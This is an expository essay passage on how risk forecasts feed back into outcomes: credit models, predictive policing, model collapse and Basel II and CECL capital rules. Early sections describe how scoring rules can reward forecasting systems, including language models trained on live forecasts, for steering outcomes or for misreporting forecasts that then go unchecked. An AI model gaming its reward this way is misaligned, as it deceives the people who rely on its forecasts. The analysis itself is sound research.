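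A bank could unintentionally create the same kind of selection by running several credit models on separate groups of borrowers and replacing the least accurate ones each year with copies of the most accurate. A model that drives very weak firms into default might well be among the most accurate.

Later work turned from training methods to how forecasters are rewarded. A proper scoring rule, such as squared error, gives forecasters their best average score when they report their honest estimate, provided the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) shows that such rules can reward manipulation when the forecast does affect the outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues find that, under fairly mild assumptions, the forecast with the best expected score almost never comes true exactly, unless it is at the edge of the possible range. In their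 toy simulations, the best-scoring forecasts were often off by more than 5–10%.

One of their examples is a newspaper that publishes an AI system's forecast of a run on a bank, which readers use to decide whether to withdraw their money. Under the response curve assumed in the example, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% each produce a run with the forecast probability. If the newspaper published the last observed rate each time, its forecast would end up at 10% if it started below 60%, and at 90% if it started above. The 10% and 90% forecasts score equally well under squared error, with an expected error of 0.09. The newspaper would get the best score by announcing that a run is certain. A run would then occur with a probability of 94.6%, and the expected error would be 0.054.

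Developers now use scores like these to train language models. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) describes training versions of GPT-OSS-120b to answer yes-or-no questions about the news, with five different scoring rules as rewards. Most versions forecast better than the original model. The events had already happened, so the forecasts could not affect them and the training could not reward steering. Training could reward steering if a model were scored on its own live forecasts and many people read and acted on them.

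The evidence that learners steer outcomes comes from mathematics and small simulations, not from banks or trading firms. The argument about downturns doesn't depend on steering, because the four links require only ordinary retraining and a positive b.

### When better information helps

A defender of risk models can reply that better information improves decisions on average. This is true for a single decision maker who knows what each possible action would lead to and is free to ignore a forecast. Such a person cannot expect to do worse by having the forecast.

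The hospital did not meet these conditions, because it knew how long patients lived with radiotherapy but not how much radiotherapy helped them. Krueger and colleagues recount a similar case, in which pneumonia patients with asthma had a lower risk in the data than others because doctors had treated them more aggressively. A hospital that gave them less care because of their low scores would have put them in danger. A loan officer can likewise learn from a default estimate how likely the firm is to fail under past lending terms, but not what cutting its credit line would do.

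Even a bank that knows the effect of its decisions may harm others. If it cuts the furniture maker's credit line, it recovers €20,000 before the firm defaults, which may be worth more to the bank than keeping the firm in business. Knowing the effect then helps the bank make a better decision for itself, but not for the supplier or the employees. Similarly, each depositor in a bank run may act sensibly on a forecast, even though their combined withdrawals leave depositors as a group worse off.

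Prediction is safer when a high score brings help that benefits everyone who gets it. The results of van Amsterdam and colleagues imply that if nobody got the help before, using the model improves outcomes, although its AUC falls. They note that most treatments reach patients only after trials have shown an average benefit, so using a model to give treatment is less likely to do harm than using one to take it away. Lenders, by contrast, seldom have trial evidence on how rescheduling a loan or cutting a credit line affects a firm.

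Which model is best depends on the loss function. Kim and Perdomo (2022), in *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity*, distinguish forecasting outcomes from steering them. If y is 1 for a good outcome and 0 for a bad one, squared error is low whenever the forecast is accurate, even if the outcome is bad. The loss 1 − y depends only on the outcome and is lowest when the outcome is good. For the furniture makers, minimising this loss would favour giving every firm a risk score of 0%, because the bank would then keep all the credit lines open. But the score would be useless as a forecast, and a bank that relied on it would set nothing aside for the six firms that default anyway.

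Kim and Perdomo avoid this conflict by predicting the outcome separately for each possible decision. For the furniture makers, such a model would estimate 6% if the bank leaves the lines open and 10% if it cuts them. The bank could then choose the decision that suits its goal without distorting the estimates. Kim and Perdomo prove that a single, fairly simple model can serve many goals, even opposite ones. Training the model requires data in which decisions were assigned at random.

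The model must also allow a decision to affect different people differently. In one example with two kinds of people and two possible decisions, each decision raises the chance of a good outcome for one kind and lowers it for the other. A logistic regression that only adds the effect of the person to the effect of the decision estimates both effects as zero and predicts 50% for everyone. Adding a term for the combination of the two fixes this case, but an analyst may not know in advance which combinations matter.

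*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) shows that if a forecast affects the outcome only through the decision it informs, a correct forecast always exists for each decision. It also proves that ordinary scoring rules can still reward wrong forecasts. Suppose very weak firms default at a rate of 40% with credit and 80% without it. An honest forecaster's expected squared error is 0.24 if the bank keeps lending and 0.16 if it stops. By claiming that 90% would default even with credit, the forecaster can persuade the bank to stop and get the better score. The bank then has no such firms with open credit lines, so nobody finds out that the 90% was wrong. As one remedy, Boeken and colleagues propose tying the forecaster's reward partly to how well the decision turns out.

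Separate estimates for each decision may still miss part of the damage in a downturn. Kim and Perdomo assume that a person's outcome depends only on their own features and the decision made about them. But when the bank cuts the furniture maker's credit line, the timber supplier loses a customer and may default on a loan from another bank.

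## How a model's outputs enter its own training data

If the timber supplier defaults, its own bank adds the default to its training data. For that bank, the default is ordinary drift, a change in the world that its model did not cause. The furniture makers' bank, however, later retrained its model on defaults that the model had helped to cause. Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, call ordinary drift "intrinsic" and drift that a model causes "performative".

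A model can affect its later training data by four routes:

1. Changed outcomes: a decision alters what happens, as when a firm defaults because the bank withdrew its credit.
2. Missing outcomes: a decision settles which outcomes anyone records. A rejected applicant never shows whether they would have repaid.
3. Changed features: people alter their own records to suit the model.
4. Generated data: a model's text, images or guesses become training examples.

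*A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, 2023) sorts feedback loops in a similar way and finds that they can reinforce or reduce a model's biases. Several loops can operate at once. The third link in the chain, in which tightening worsens the outcome, is an example of changed outcomes. The other routes can make a model's estimates wrong even if the bank's decisions cause no defaults.

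### When the decision changes the outcome

A lender's inquiry about a consumer can lower the consumer's credit score, but the scoring rule counts several inquiries within 14 days as one. Someone whose second inquiry falls just after the cut-off therefore gets a lower score than someone with the same credit report whose inquiry falls just before it. In *Self-Fulfilling Credit Scores*, Duarte and Fonseca (2026) compared people on either side of the cut-off. An extra counted inquiry lowered scores by five points on average. Consumers with clean records defaulted no more often, but among those with earlier negative marks on their records, defaults rose by 3.2 percentage points over two years. For that group, the researchers estimate that at least 13% of the relationship between scores and default is self-fulfilling.

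This is direct evidence for the third link, but only for consumers who had already had trouble with debt, and it involves neither retraining nor a slump. It also suggests that using a single feedback strength for all borrowers is a poor approximation. Public Citizen's *Study finds credit score changes affect default rate* summarises work by Amiyatosh Purnanandam and Alexander Wirth, who used a regulatory change in March 2020 and also found that a new rating can affect whether a borrower defaults, even when the borrower's underlying record is the same.

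### Two districts and one police officer

Missing outcomes can mislead a model even when its decisions change nothing in the world. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues show this with an urn of coloured balls in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017). A precinct has one officer and two districts, A and B. Suppose the urn starts with ten red balls for past crime records in A and ten black balls for those in B. Each morning the precinct draws a ball, sends the officer to the district its colour represents, and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, the precinct adds another ball of the same colour. Patrols don't affect crime in this model, and the officer finds crime at the true rate for the district visited.

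Suppose the officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B. Patrols in proportion to crime would give B 11/21 of the visits, or 52.4%. While visits are evenly split, B produces 52.4% of the new records. But once B gets 52.4% of the visits, it produces 54.8% of the new records, because it has more visits as well as more crime per visit. Ensign and colleagues prove that B eventually gets practically all the visits. If the two districts have the same crime rate, the final split depends on chance and the starting records. With one ball each at the start, every split is equally likely.

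The shift toward B can be very slow, however. Leaving chance aside, B's share of the balls in this example would reach 60% when the urn held about 1,400 balls, and 90% only after more than 300 billion. The shift is faster when crime rates differ more or when the model discards old records. Ensign and colleagues simulated two districts of Oakland, California, with an estimated 3.69 and 2.82 drug incidents a day, and gave each ball a 1% chance of disappearing each round. A proportional split would have given the busier district 56.7% of the patrols, but the simulated precinct ended up sending all of them there.

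Crime reports from residents reduce the error, because they enter the data no matter where the officer is. If the precinct gives reports and discoveries equal weight in the example with 10% and 11%, B ends up with 53.6% of the visits, about one percentage point too many. This assumes that residents report crime at its true rate.

The proposed correction discards a larger share of the records from the district that the officer visits more. After each discovery, the precinct draws a second ball and adds the new record only if the colours differ. Suppose B gets 90% of the visits. The officer finds a crime in B on 9.9% of days, and the precinct keeps a tenth of these records, so it adds a record from B on 0.99% of days. The officer finds a crime in A on 1% of days, and the precinct keeps nine-tenths of these records, so it adds one from A on 0.9% of days. The ratio of B's added records to A's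 is 11 to 10, the same as the ratio of their crime rates.

Ensign and colleagues also tested the correction on a simulation of PredPol, a commercial program for directing patrols. The corrected predictions fluctuated around the right split but were still very noisy. The researchers warn that the correction may fail if officers or residents notice crime more readily in one district than in the other.

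### Rejected applicants after a downturn

Lenders have the same problem, which researchers call selective labels. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the example of bail, where a judge who detains a defendant never learns what the defendant would have done if released. The policing correction works because the officer still visits both districts sometimes, but a lender may have made no loans to some groups of applicants and so have no outcomes from them to reweight. *Hidden Tails* (2026) examines 390,644 applications to the American online lender LendingClub in 2012, of which 53,367 became loans. About 46% of the applications had a credit score below 660, and none of these became loans.

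After a downturn, the lack of repayment data on rejected applicants can keep credit tight for too long. Suppose a bank rejects any applicant with an estimated default risk above 8%. In normal years 4% of cafés default, and in a slump 12% do. The bank retrains its model, scores cafés at 12% and stops lending to them. When the slump ends, their risk returns to 4%, but the bank makes no new café loans, so it gets no data that would lower the estimate. If it had instead scored cafés at 4% when their true rate was 12%, it would have kept lending, seen the defaults and raised the estimate. Retraining therefore corrects underestimates more reliably than overestimates.

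The bank in the earlier example that kept its credit lines cut was also stuck, but it was observing real defaults that its own cuts had caused. The bank that rejects cafés may not have caused any defaults. If it trains only on recent loans, cafés will eventually drop out of its data, and the model will score them based on how other businesses perform.

The gap can also make risk estimates too low. Loan officers sometimes overrule a model because of information missing from its data, such as a court judgment against the applicant. If officers lend during the slump only to cafés whose owners they know to be sound, those loans will do well, and a model fitted to them will score cafés in general as safe. When the bank later lets the model approve café loans by itself, defaults will rise.

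*Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) gives rare evidence of how much default rates differ between accepted applicants and all applicants. Monedo, an online lender, approved 1,967 small loans in Spain at random, and 66% of these borrowers fell at least three months behind, compared with 39% of applicants accepted in the usual way. Rejections can't explain the whole difference, because even if all 18,047 rejected applicants in the data had failed to repay, the rate for accepted and rejected applicants together would have been only 58%. The random sample must have differed in some other way too, perhaps in when people applied.

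A lender that watches only its model's precision (the share of approved applicants who repay) and recall (the share of good payers it approves) may not notice the problem. In *The Impact of Pseudo-Science in Financial Loans Risk Prediction*, Scarone and Baeza-Yates (2025) simulated a bank that adds only approved applicants to its training data. As the bank retrained its model, precision and recall improved while overall accuracy fell slightly.

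Statisticians have developed many methods, known as reject inference, for guessing the missing outcomes. Kozodoi and colleagues tested several, including their own, and concluded that such methods can improve a credit model only modestly. They expect larger gains from correcting how lenders evaluate models. Bücker (2026), in *The price of a weak shadow variable*, explains that one popular approach fails because it requires information that predicts repayment but played no part in the decision to lend, and a competent lender will already have used any such information.

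### Applicants who adapt to the model

People who know or guess what a model rewards may change their records to suit it, which computer scientists call strategic classification. The furniture maker might delay paying its supplier so that its balance looks healthy when the bank checks, although its risk of default is no lower. Once enough firms do this, the bank's next model will give less weight to balances, and firms with genuinely healthy ones will score worse than they should.

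Sometimes the change is a real improvement. *Does Knowing Your FICO Score Change Financial Behavior?*, by Homonoff, O'Brien and Sussman, describes a field experiment with over 400,000 student loan borrowers. The researchers told some of them that they could look up their FICO score, a widely used American credit score, and those borrowers' late payments fell and their scores rose. Trying to look safer can also backfire. In *Credit Building or Credit Crumbling?*, Burke, Jamison and colleagues encouraged randomly chosen consumers to take out a loan designed to build a repayment record. On average their scores did not change, but the loans caused some people to fall behind on debts they already had.

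A lender that looks only at applications can't tell window dressing from real improvement, because both make the records look better. The difference shows up later, in repayments. Neither study followed a lender through a downturn, so neither shows whether such behaviour makes downturns worse.

### Models trained on generated text

In 2024 Shumailov and colleagues drew wide attention to the effects of training generative models on the output of earlier ones. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) describes model collapse as a gradual loss of quality over repeated rounds of this training, mainly because each round loses some information about the real data. Suppose a phrase occurs in one in a thousand of the sentences a model generates, and a developer trains the next model on a thousand of those sentences. There is a 37% chance that none of them contains the phrase. In that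 case, if the developer uses no other data and the new model reproduces its training data faithfully, the phrase is permanently lost.

The danger of collapse is greatest when generated data replaces real data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) shows that collapse does not occur if developers keep the real data and add generated data to it. The resulting model may still be worse than one trained on real data alone. According to *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025), too much accumulated generated data can degrade it.

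Hardt asks how quickly an initial error fades when each new training set mixes fresh real text with text from the latest model. If λ is the generated share, then

new error = λ × old error

where the error is the difference between the model's word probabilities and those of real text. Even if 90% of the text is generated, only 35% of the error remains after ten rounds. Keeping all the old data slows this down considerably. If half of each round's text is real, the error falls below a tenth of its initial size in four rounds when developers discard earlier data. If they instead add each round's text to a growing pool that starts at the size of one round, it takes about 125 rounds.

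Accumulating data prevents collapse in one result and delays improvement in the other because the two results concern different errors. Hardt assumes unlimited data in every round, so no rare phrase can vanish by chance, and a model trained only on its own output would not change. The old pool preserves rare phrases when data is limited, but it also preserves any mistakes the first model made.

The equation resembles the one for defaults, with λ in place of b. In lending, the feedback adds to the underlying default rate, so the stable point lies above that rate. Generated text replaces real text rather than adding to it, so the stable point is the real text. Mixing the two therefore slows learning but doesn't amplify anything, as long as the people who write the real text have not started to copy the models.

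A credit model's outputs enter its own training data when a lender fills in the missing outcomes of rejected applicants with the model's guesses and then trains on them. Kozodoi and colleagues warn that errors in such guesses can carry over from one round of training to the next.

### A default rate that rises after retraining

Suppose a lender retrains its model in January, and over the following year its default rate rises from 4% to 5%. Ordinary drift or any of the four routes could have caused the increase.

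| Explanation | Where the extra defaults appear | What else the lender would find |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary drift | Among similar borrowers generally, including those whose terms did not change | Defaults also rise at lenders that did not retrain |
| Changed outcomes | Among borrowers whose terms the lender tightened because of the new scores | Equally weak borrowers just on the other side of a cut-off default less |
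| Missing outcomes | Among types of applicant that the lender used to reject or pick by hand | Other types of borrower default as often as before |
| Changed features | Among borrowers whose records improved shortly before they applied | Features that are hard to alter still predict default as well as before |
| Generated data | Among types of borrower whose past outcomes the lender had guessed | Refitting the model without the guesses changes their scores |

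We cannot tell these explanations apart from the overall rate alone, because it also depends on the mix of borrowers. If the new model leads the lender to accept more weak applicants, the rate rises even though no borrower has become riskier.

Standard software for detecting drift would also not establish whether a model's outputs have affected its training data. In simulations, Gower-Winter and colleagues tried two common detectors on data with self-fulfilling feedback. One, which monitors for rising prediction errors, missed the feedback in every test, because feedback can make predictions more accurate. The other monitors the data themselves and often detected a change, but it cannot show whether the model caused it. Once retraining has reached a stable point, there is no longer a change to detect.

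Changed outcomes are hardest to separate from ordinary drift in a slump, when the lender tightens terms for the firms that the slump has hit hardest. The record of past models also becomes unreliable. Hardt estimates feedback strength by dividing one change in the estimate by the change before it. In the earlier example, where b was 0.4, the bank's estimate rose from 4.33% to 4.73% and then to 4.89%. Dividing the second increase by the first gives 0.4, the correct value. When the slump ended, the next estimate fell to 3.96%, and the same method gives about −6. Hardt notes that the method fails when the underlying rate or the feedback itself varies over time.

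That leaves comparing similar borrowers whom the lender treated differently, either by accident, as with the 14-day rule, or in an experiment. Comparisons with other lenders are less reliable, because tighter credit at one bank can cause defaults at another, as it did with the timber supplier.

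## How risk-based capital rules deepen a credit contraction

When the furniture makers' bank cuts a credit line because of a high score, the decision concerns one customer. Under capital rules, the same scores can put pressure on all the bank's lending, including loans to firms whose own risk hasn't changed. Many banks follow the same rules, so they may face this pressure at the same time.

The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank supervisors that sets international standards, published its first capital accord, Basel I, in 1988. Under Basel I, the risk weight depended only on the type of borrower. *Cyclical implications of minimum capital requirements* (Heid, 2005) gives the weights as 0% for OECD governments, 20% for banks in OECD countries, 50% for mortgages and 100% for companies. With a requirement of 8%, a €100 loan to a company needed €8 of capital whether the company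 was thriving or close to failure. Banks therefore had a reason to get rid of safe company loans and keep risky ones, which earned more interest for the same capital. In Basel II, published in 2004, the committee tried to remove this incentive with the internal ratings-based (IRB) approach, in which the risk weight rises with the bank's own estimate of the borrower's probability of default (PD).

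### Two early warnings

In May 2001, while the committee was consulting on its proposals, seven academics sent it a highly critical paper, *An Academic Response to Basel II* (Daníelsson, Embrechts and colleagues, 2001). It argued that banks' models treated risk like the weather, which forecasts don't affect. This mistake hardly matters in calm times, because banks differ and their actions roughly cancel out. But in a crisis, banks with similar models act alike, and the effects add up. The paper also predicted that risk-based rules would lead banks to lend too much at the peak of a boom, when measured risk is low, and too little in the slump.

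Kashyap and Stein (2004) pointed out in *Cyclical implications of the Basel II capital standards* that defaults in a recession reduce a bank's capital while the higher risk of its remaining borrowers raises the amount it needs, and that both effects put pressure on its lending.

Kashyap and Stein objected that Basel II treats two different situations alike. If one firm is riskier than another today, a higher capital charge on its loan helps the bank price the loan properly. If a firm becomes riskier because of a recession, the same increase comes when capital is scarce throughout the banking system, so the economy loses more lending. They did not object to higher charges for riskier loans in general, and they accepted that some fall in lending is reasonable in a recession because fewer projects are worth financing.

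### The formula for company loans

The Basel Committee's *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005) explains the formula that turns a PD into a capital requirement. It estimates how many similar borrowers would default in an extremely bad year and requires enough capital to cover the losses beyond those of a normal year. As a share of the loan, the requirement is

K = LGD × [N((G(PD) + √R × G(0.999)) / √(1 − R)) − PD] × maturity factor

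The terms work as follows:

- G(PD) converts the PD into a threshold, using the bell-shaped normal distribution. In the underlying model, a firm defaults if the value of its assets falls below this threshold. For a PD of 1%, the threshold is 2.33 standard deviations below the average.
- G(0.999) represents a state of the economy so bad that a worse one should occur only once in a thousand years. It equals 3.09.
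- R is the asset correlation, which measures how closely a firm's fortunes follow the economy. It falls from 24% for the safest firms to 12% for the riskiest, because weak firms more often fail for reasons of their own. For large firms, R = 0.12 + 0.12 × e^(−50 × PD), to a very close approximation.
- N converts the result back into a default rate, the one to expect in the extremely bad year.
- Subtracting the PD removes the losses of a normal year, which the bank should cover from its income and reserves.
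- The maturity factor raises the requirement for longer loans. It equals 1 for a one-year loan.

The table shows the calculation for a large company and an LGD of 45%.

| Step | PD of 1% | PD of 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Asset correlation R | 19.3% | 16.4% |
| Default rate in the extremely bad year | 14.0% | 19.0% |
| After subtracting the PD | 13.0% | 17.0% |
| Capital for a one-year loan | 5.9% | 7.7% |
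| Maturity factor for a loan of 2.5 years | 1.26 | 1.20 |
| Capital for a loan of 2.5 years | 7.4% | 9.2% |
| Risk weight for a loan of 2.5 years | 92.3% | 114.9% |

The risk weights in the last row match those in the official table, *Illustrative IRB Risk Weights* (2019). Doubling the PD raises the requirement by 31% for a one-year loan and by 24% for a 2.5-year loan. The increase is less than proportional, partly because the formula assumes a lower correlation for riskier firms.

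The rules require less capital for loans to small firms. If the furniture maker's annual sales are €5 million or less, a €100,000 loan to it for 2.5 years needs about €7,100 of capital at a PD of 2% and €9,600 at 6%. After the bank refits its model and assigns similar firms a PD of 10%, such a loan needs €11,700.

The formula takes the state of the economy as given, so it does not account for the possibility that banks make a bad year worse by meeting their capital requirements. Daníelsson and colleagues had complained about this omission. The Basel Committee intended the PD to be the default rate under normal business conditions. If a bank enters a PD that a recession has already raised, the formula adds an extreme downturn to the one already under way.

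### A bank that has to shrink

Suppose a bank has loans of 100 and capital of 8.8. The average risk weight is 100% and the capital requirement is 8% of risk-weighted assets, so the bank needs capital of 8.0 and has a buffer of 0.8. In a mild recession, it writes off loans worth 0.5, which leaves loans of 99.5 and capital of 8.3. Its borrowers' probabilities of default also rise, which raises the average risk weight to 115%. The bank now needs capital of 9.2 for every 100 of loans, so its capital can support loans of only 8.3/0.092, or about 90. It has to shrink its lending by about 9%.

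Under fixed weights, capital of 8.3 would support loans of almost 104, and the bank would not have to cut lending. The losses use up part of its buffer, but the higher risk weights push it below the minimum.

The bank can avoid shrinking by raising a little under 0.9 of new capital. It can also shrink less by cutting its riskiest loans first. A loan to a large company with a PD of 6% has a risk weight of about 160%, so the bank would need to cut only 6.7 of such loans instead of 9.3 of average ones. This helps the bank but hurts weak firms like the furniture maker, which are also the least likely to find another lender.

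Fixed weights don't protect borrowers if losses are large enough. In Kashyap and Stein's example, a bank with loans of 100 and capital of 8 loses 4.5 when ten of its loans default. Under the fixed weights of Basel I, it is 3.7 short of the capital it needs. If the requirement for the remaining loans rises from 8% to 10%, it is 5.5 short, so two-thirds of that shortfall would have arisen under fixed weights. Kashyap and Stein also cite research by Joe Peek and Eric Rosengren, which found that in New England during the recession of 1990–91, long before Basel II, the banks that lost the most capital cut their lending the most.

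To estimate how much Basel II would add, Kashyap and Stein applied its formula to a fixed set of companies from December 1998 to December 2002, a period with marked slowdowns in America and Europe. They started with 3,599 companies rated by Standard & Poor's and dropped companies in the year after they defaulted. The capital charges generally rose by 30–45%, so the 15% in the example above is modest. When they used estimates from the consulting firm KMV, which uses share prices, charges rose by 83% for companies that started with good credit quality. Charges for weaker companies rose by only 3%, because they were already high in 1998 and had little room to increase.

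These figures are for an unchanging set of borrowers, so they overstate how much an actual bank's capital requirements would rise. Kashyap and Stein held the set fixed because a bank can keep its average requirement steady in a recession by dropping risky customers, which is the behaviour that worries regulators.

### Accurate this year or steady over the cycle

KMV's charges for good companies rose more than Standard & Poor's because KMV makes point-in-time estimates, which give the chance that a firm will default in the coming year under current conditions. Standard & Poor's makes through-the-cycle estimates, which leave out the ups and downs of the economy, for example by averaging over good and bad years.

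Suppose that 1% of a group of large companies default in each of six good years and 4% in each of three bad years, an average of 2% a year. A bank that uses point-in-time estimates needs €7.40 of capital in good years and €11.20 in bad years for every €100 it lends these companies for 2.5 years. A bank that uses through-the-cycle estimates needs €9.20 in every year.

The point-in-time estimates are better calibrated each year, as long as the model responds promptly when the economy turns. The through-the-cycle estimate is right only on average over the whole cycle, since it is twice the actual default rate in good years and half of it in bad years. It need not be worse at discriminating between safer and riskier firms. If every firm's risk rises and falls together, both methods rank the firms in the same order. A bank that smooths its estimates therefore gets steadier capital requirements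 but worse calibration from year to year. Smoothing also makes the model harder to check, because a nine-year average can't be tested against one year's defaults.

Most rating systems fall somewhere between the two. Standard & Poor's aims to rate companies through the cycle, yet capital charges based on its ratings still rose considerably. Gordy and Howells (2004), in *Procyclicality in Basel II*, likewise tied the problem to how much banks' ratings respond to changes in borrowers' default risk. Even a bank that smooths its capital estimates may give its loan officers point-in-time scores, which may still lead them to cut the furniture maker's credit line.

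Much of this procyclicality occurs without retraining. Under the IRB approach, a bank sorts borrowers into grades and gives each grade a PD based on its long-run average default rate. In a recession, a point-in-time system moves many firms to worse grades, which immediately raises the bank's capital requirement. New defaults change each grade's PD much more slowly. If a grade's default rate has averaged 2% over ten years and a 6% year replaces a 2% year, its PD rises only to 2.4%. The capital rules strengthen the first two links in the chain, but long averages weaken the fourth, in which worse outcomes raise the next estimate.

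### Tighter credit and safer banks

Banks can prepare for a recession by holding larger capital buffers, which the example of the shrinking bank leaves out. *The Procyclical Effects of Bank Capital Regulation* (Repullo and Suarez, 2012) compares Basel I with Basel II using a model in which banks choose their buffers. Most of the model's parameter values are based on American data from before the 2007 crisis.

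The economy in the model is either in expansion, when 1% of loans default each year, or in recession, when 3.6% do. Expansions last five years on average and recessions 2.8. Each business needs a loan in two consecutive years and cannot change banks after the first, because a new bank would know too little about it. A bank can raise money from shareholders before the first year but not before the second. If it is short of capital in the second year, some of its customers get no loan, which economists call credit rationing.

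Repullo and Suarez count only the safest kind of capital, for which the Basel I minimum is 4% of company loans. In their model, the Basel II minimum is 3.2% in expansions and 5.5% in recessions. The Basel II minimum also averages 4%, so differences between the results under the two rules come from variation in the requirement, not its level.

| Result | Basel I | Basel II |
|---|---|---|
| Second-year loans refused, expansion continues | 2.4% | 0.9% |
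| Second-year loans refused, recession begins | 2.4% | 12.6% |
| Second-year loans refused, recession continues | 9.3% | 12.4% |
| Second-year loans refused, recession ends | 9.3% | 5.3% |
| Second-year loans refused, average | 4.9% | 5.6% |
| Banks that fail each year | 0.86% | 0.61% |

The jump to 12.6% occurs even though banks prepare for it. Under Basel II, a bank that starts in an expansion holds capital of 6.9% of its loans, a buffer of more than three percentage points. Over the year it earns 1.3 points in interest, spends 3.0 setting up new loans and loses about 0.5 on defaults. The remaining 4.7% is enough if the expansion continues, but if a recession begins, the bank needs 5.5% and can serve only about 86% of its customers. Under Basel I, a similar bank ends the year with about 4.5% and still needs only 4%.

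The higher requirement also protects banks when defaults are most common, so fewer of them fail under Basel II. Repullo and Suarez added up the gains to borrowers and subtracted the cost of insuring deposits and the wider damage from bank failures. By this measure, Basel II was better unless the wider damage was below about 5% of the failed banks' assets. The result surprised them because they had expected lost lending to matter more. When the damage was about 25%, the Basel II requirements were close to optimal. Above that, the best requirements were higher but varied less over the cycle. Regulators moved in that direction after the crisis with Basel III and its countercyclical buffers.

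So a rule can be strongly procyclical and still better than a steadier one. However, the model may underestimate the harm from lost lending because it leaves out the third and fourth links: a firm that gets no loan does no harm to its suppliers, and the default rate in a recession doesn't depend on how many loans banks refuse. The amount of rationing also depends heavily on the assumptions. When Repullo and Suarez raised the extra annual cost of shareholders' funds from 8% to 9%, banks held smaller buffers, and the share of loans refused at the start of a recession rose from 12.6% to 20.2%. When they instead made expansions last six years on average rather than five, the share rose to 18.2%.

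### How much buffers help

Heid, writing for Germany's central bank before Basel II took effect, expected the rules to have only moderate effects on the economy. In Heid's model, a bank divides its money between loans and safe bonds and keeps enough capital above the required minimum to make a breach unlikely. When the requirement rises by one percentage point, the bank raises its capital ratio by only about half a point and lets this buffer shrink by the rest. Capital ratios therefore swing about half as much as the requirements.

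Lending can still fall sharply when a bank's capital ratio rises by only half as much as the requirement. In the earlier example, the requirement rises from 8.0% to 9.2% of loans. By Heid's estimate, the bank would raise its own ratio from 8.8% to 9.4%. With capital of 8.3, it could then lend about 88, slightly less than if it kept no buffer. A bank that kept its whole buffer of 0.8 percentage points would have to cut lending further, to 83.

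Heid's conclusion about the economy also depends on how much output responds to loan rates. If all banks used the most risk-sensitive approach and output responded fairly strongly to those rates, an initial fall in demand would grow by about a tenth. Heid compares this with a total effect of 1 to 1.5 times the initial fall and calls the estimates crude. They come from a model of the whole economy with a single typical bank, so they don't show what happens to firms that depend on a bank with little capital.

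Kashyap and Stein had a more general reason to doubt that buffers would solve the problem. Banks choose a buffer for the conditions they expect, and a recession is usually worse than they expected. Repullo and Suarez found a similar result even for banks that know the exact chance of a recession. Holding capital is expensive, so these banks accept that they'll sometimes have to turn customers away. In the example, the bank would have needed to start with about 9.7 in capital instead of 8.8 to keep all its remaining loans.

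### Provisions for expected losses

Risk estimates also affect a bank's capital through provisions, the amounts it subtracts from its profit, and so from its capital, to cover losses on its loans. Under the older incurred-loss rules, a bank made a provision only once it had evidence that a loan was in trouble. Two newer standards require provisions for expected losses: IFRS 9, which took effect in 2018 and applies in Europe and many other countries, and the American current expected credit loss rule (CECL), which many large banks adopted in 2020.

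Under IFRS 9, a bank provides for one year of expected losses on a healthy loan, but for the loan's whole remaining life once the risk has risen significantly. Under CECL, it provides for the whole life from the start. Suppose the furniture maker has a €100,000 loan to repay in one sum after three years, and the LGD is 45%. With a PD of 2% a year, the provision is €900 under IFRS 9 and about €2,600 under CECL, ignoring interest. If the PD rises to 6% a year and the bank expects it to stay there, the provision rises to about €7,600 under both. The increase reduces the bank's capital by about €6,700 under IFRS 9 and €5,000 under CECL, while the risk-weight formula raises the capital requirement for a loan of similar length by only about €2,500.

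CECL can also discourage new lending directly. As Dejuan-Bitria (2026) notes in *Processing forward-looking loan loss provisions*, a bank books the expected loss when it makes a loan but earns the interest only over the following years. Each new loan therefore reduces the bank's capital at first, which matters most when the bank is already close to its minimum.

Whether expected-loss rules make downturns worse depends on how early banks foresee the downturns. A bank that foresees a slump two years ahead builds up provisions while profits are good and needs fewer later, while a bank taken by surprise has to make them all at once, just as the slump begins. Before CECL, the US expected-loss rule, took effect, a Federal Reserve paper concluded that it would generally make reserves less procyclical than the old rule did. American banks disputed this, according to the Risk.net article *Banks question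 CECL procyclicality research*. *From Incurred to Expected Loss* (Abad, Ikeda and Suarez, 2025) uses a model to estimate that the change in rules makes bank lending more sensitive to economic conditions.

There is less evidence from actual lending. Ertan (2019), in *Expected Losses, Unexpected Costs?*, found that banks affected by the switch to IFRS 9 cut their lending to small and medium-sized firms by 23% relative to other banks. Firms that borrowed from those banks received less funding, which suggests that the banks were less willing to lend rather than that firms wanted fewer loans. But the study predates the pandemic, so it shows that the new rule can reduce lending to risky firms, not that it enlarges the swings between good years and bad.

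The pandemic recession of 2020 provided a better test, because some American banks had adopted CECL and others had not. According to a VoxChina research summary, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that banks already using CECL increased their provisions and reduced loan growth during the recession. Yang (2025) found a similar reduction in the supply of credit. These are the most direct results so far, and they suggest that CECL enlarged the swing in lending.

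However, they come from a single recession that no model could have predicted, so they show CECL at its worst. A Basel Committee review, *The procyclicality of loan loss provisions* (2021), warned that government support during the pandemic makes the effect of the accounting rules hard to isolate, and called for more robust evidence before regulators intervene. The comparison between banks may also understate the effect of forward-looking estimates on lending. According to *The Anticipatory Real Effects of Accounting Standard Change* (2026), banks had to build more forward-looking risk systems well before they adopted CECL, and the understatement would arise if late adopters were already using those systems for lending decisions in 2020.

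## What banks did in 2008 and 2020

Kashyap and Stein, like Repullo and Suarez, had to use calculations and simulations to estimate how risk-based capital rules would affect lending. The recessions that began in 2008 and 2020 let researchers measure what banks did. To isolate the effect of the rules, researchers need to compare loans whose capital charge rose with similar loans whose charge did not, because in any recession firms want fewer loans and banks lose money, which can reduce lending whatever the rules are.

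### One firm under two sets of rules

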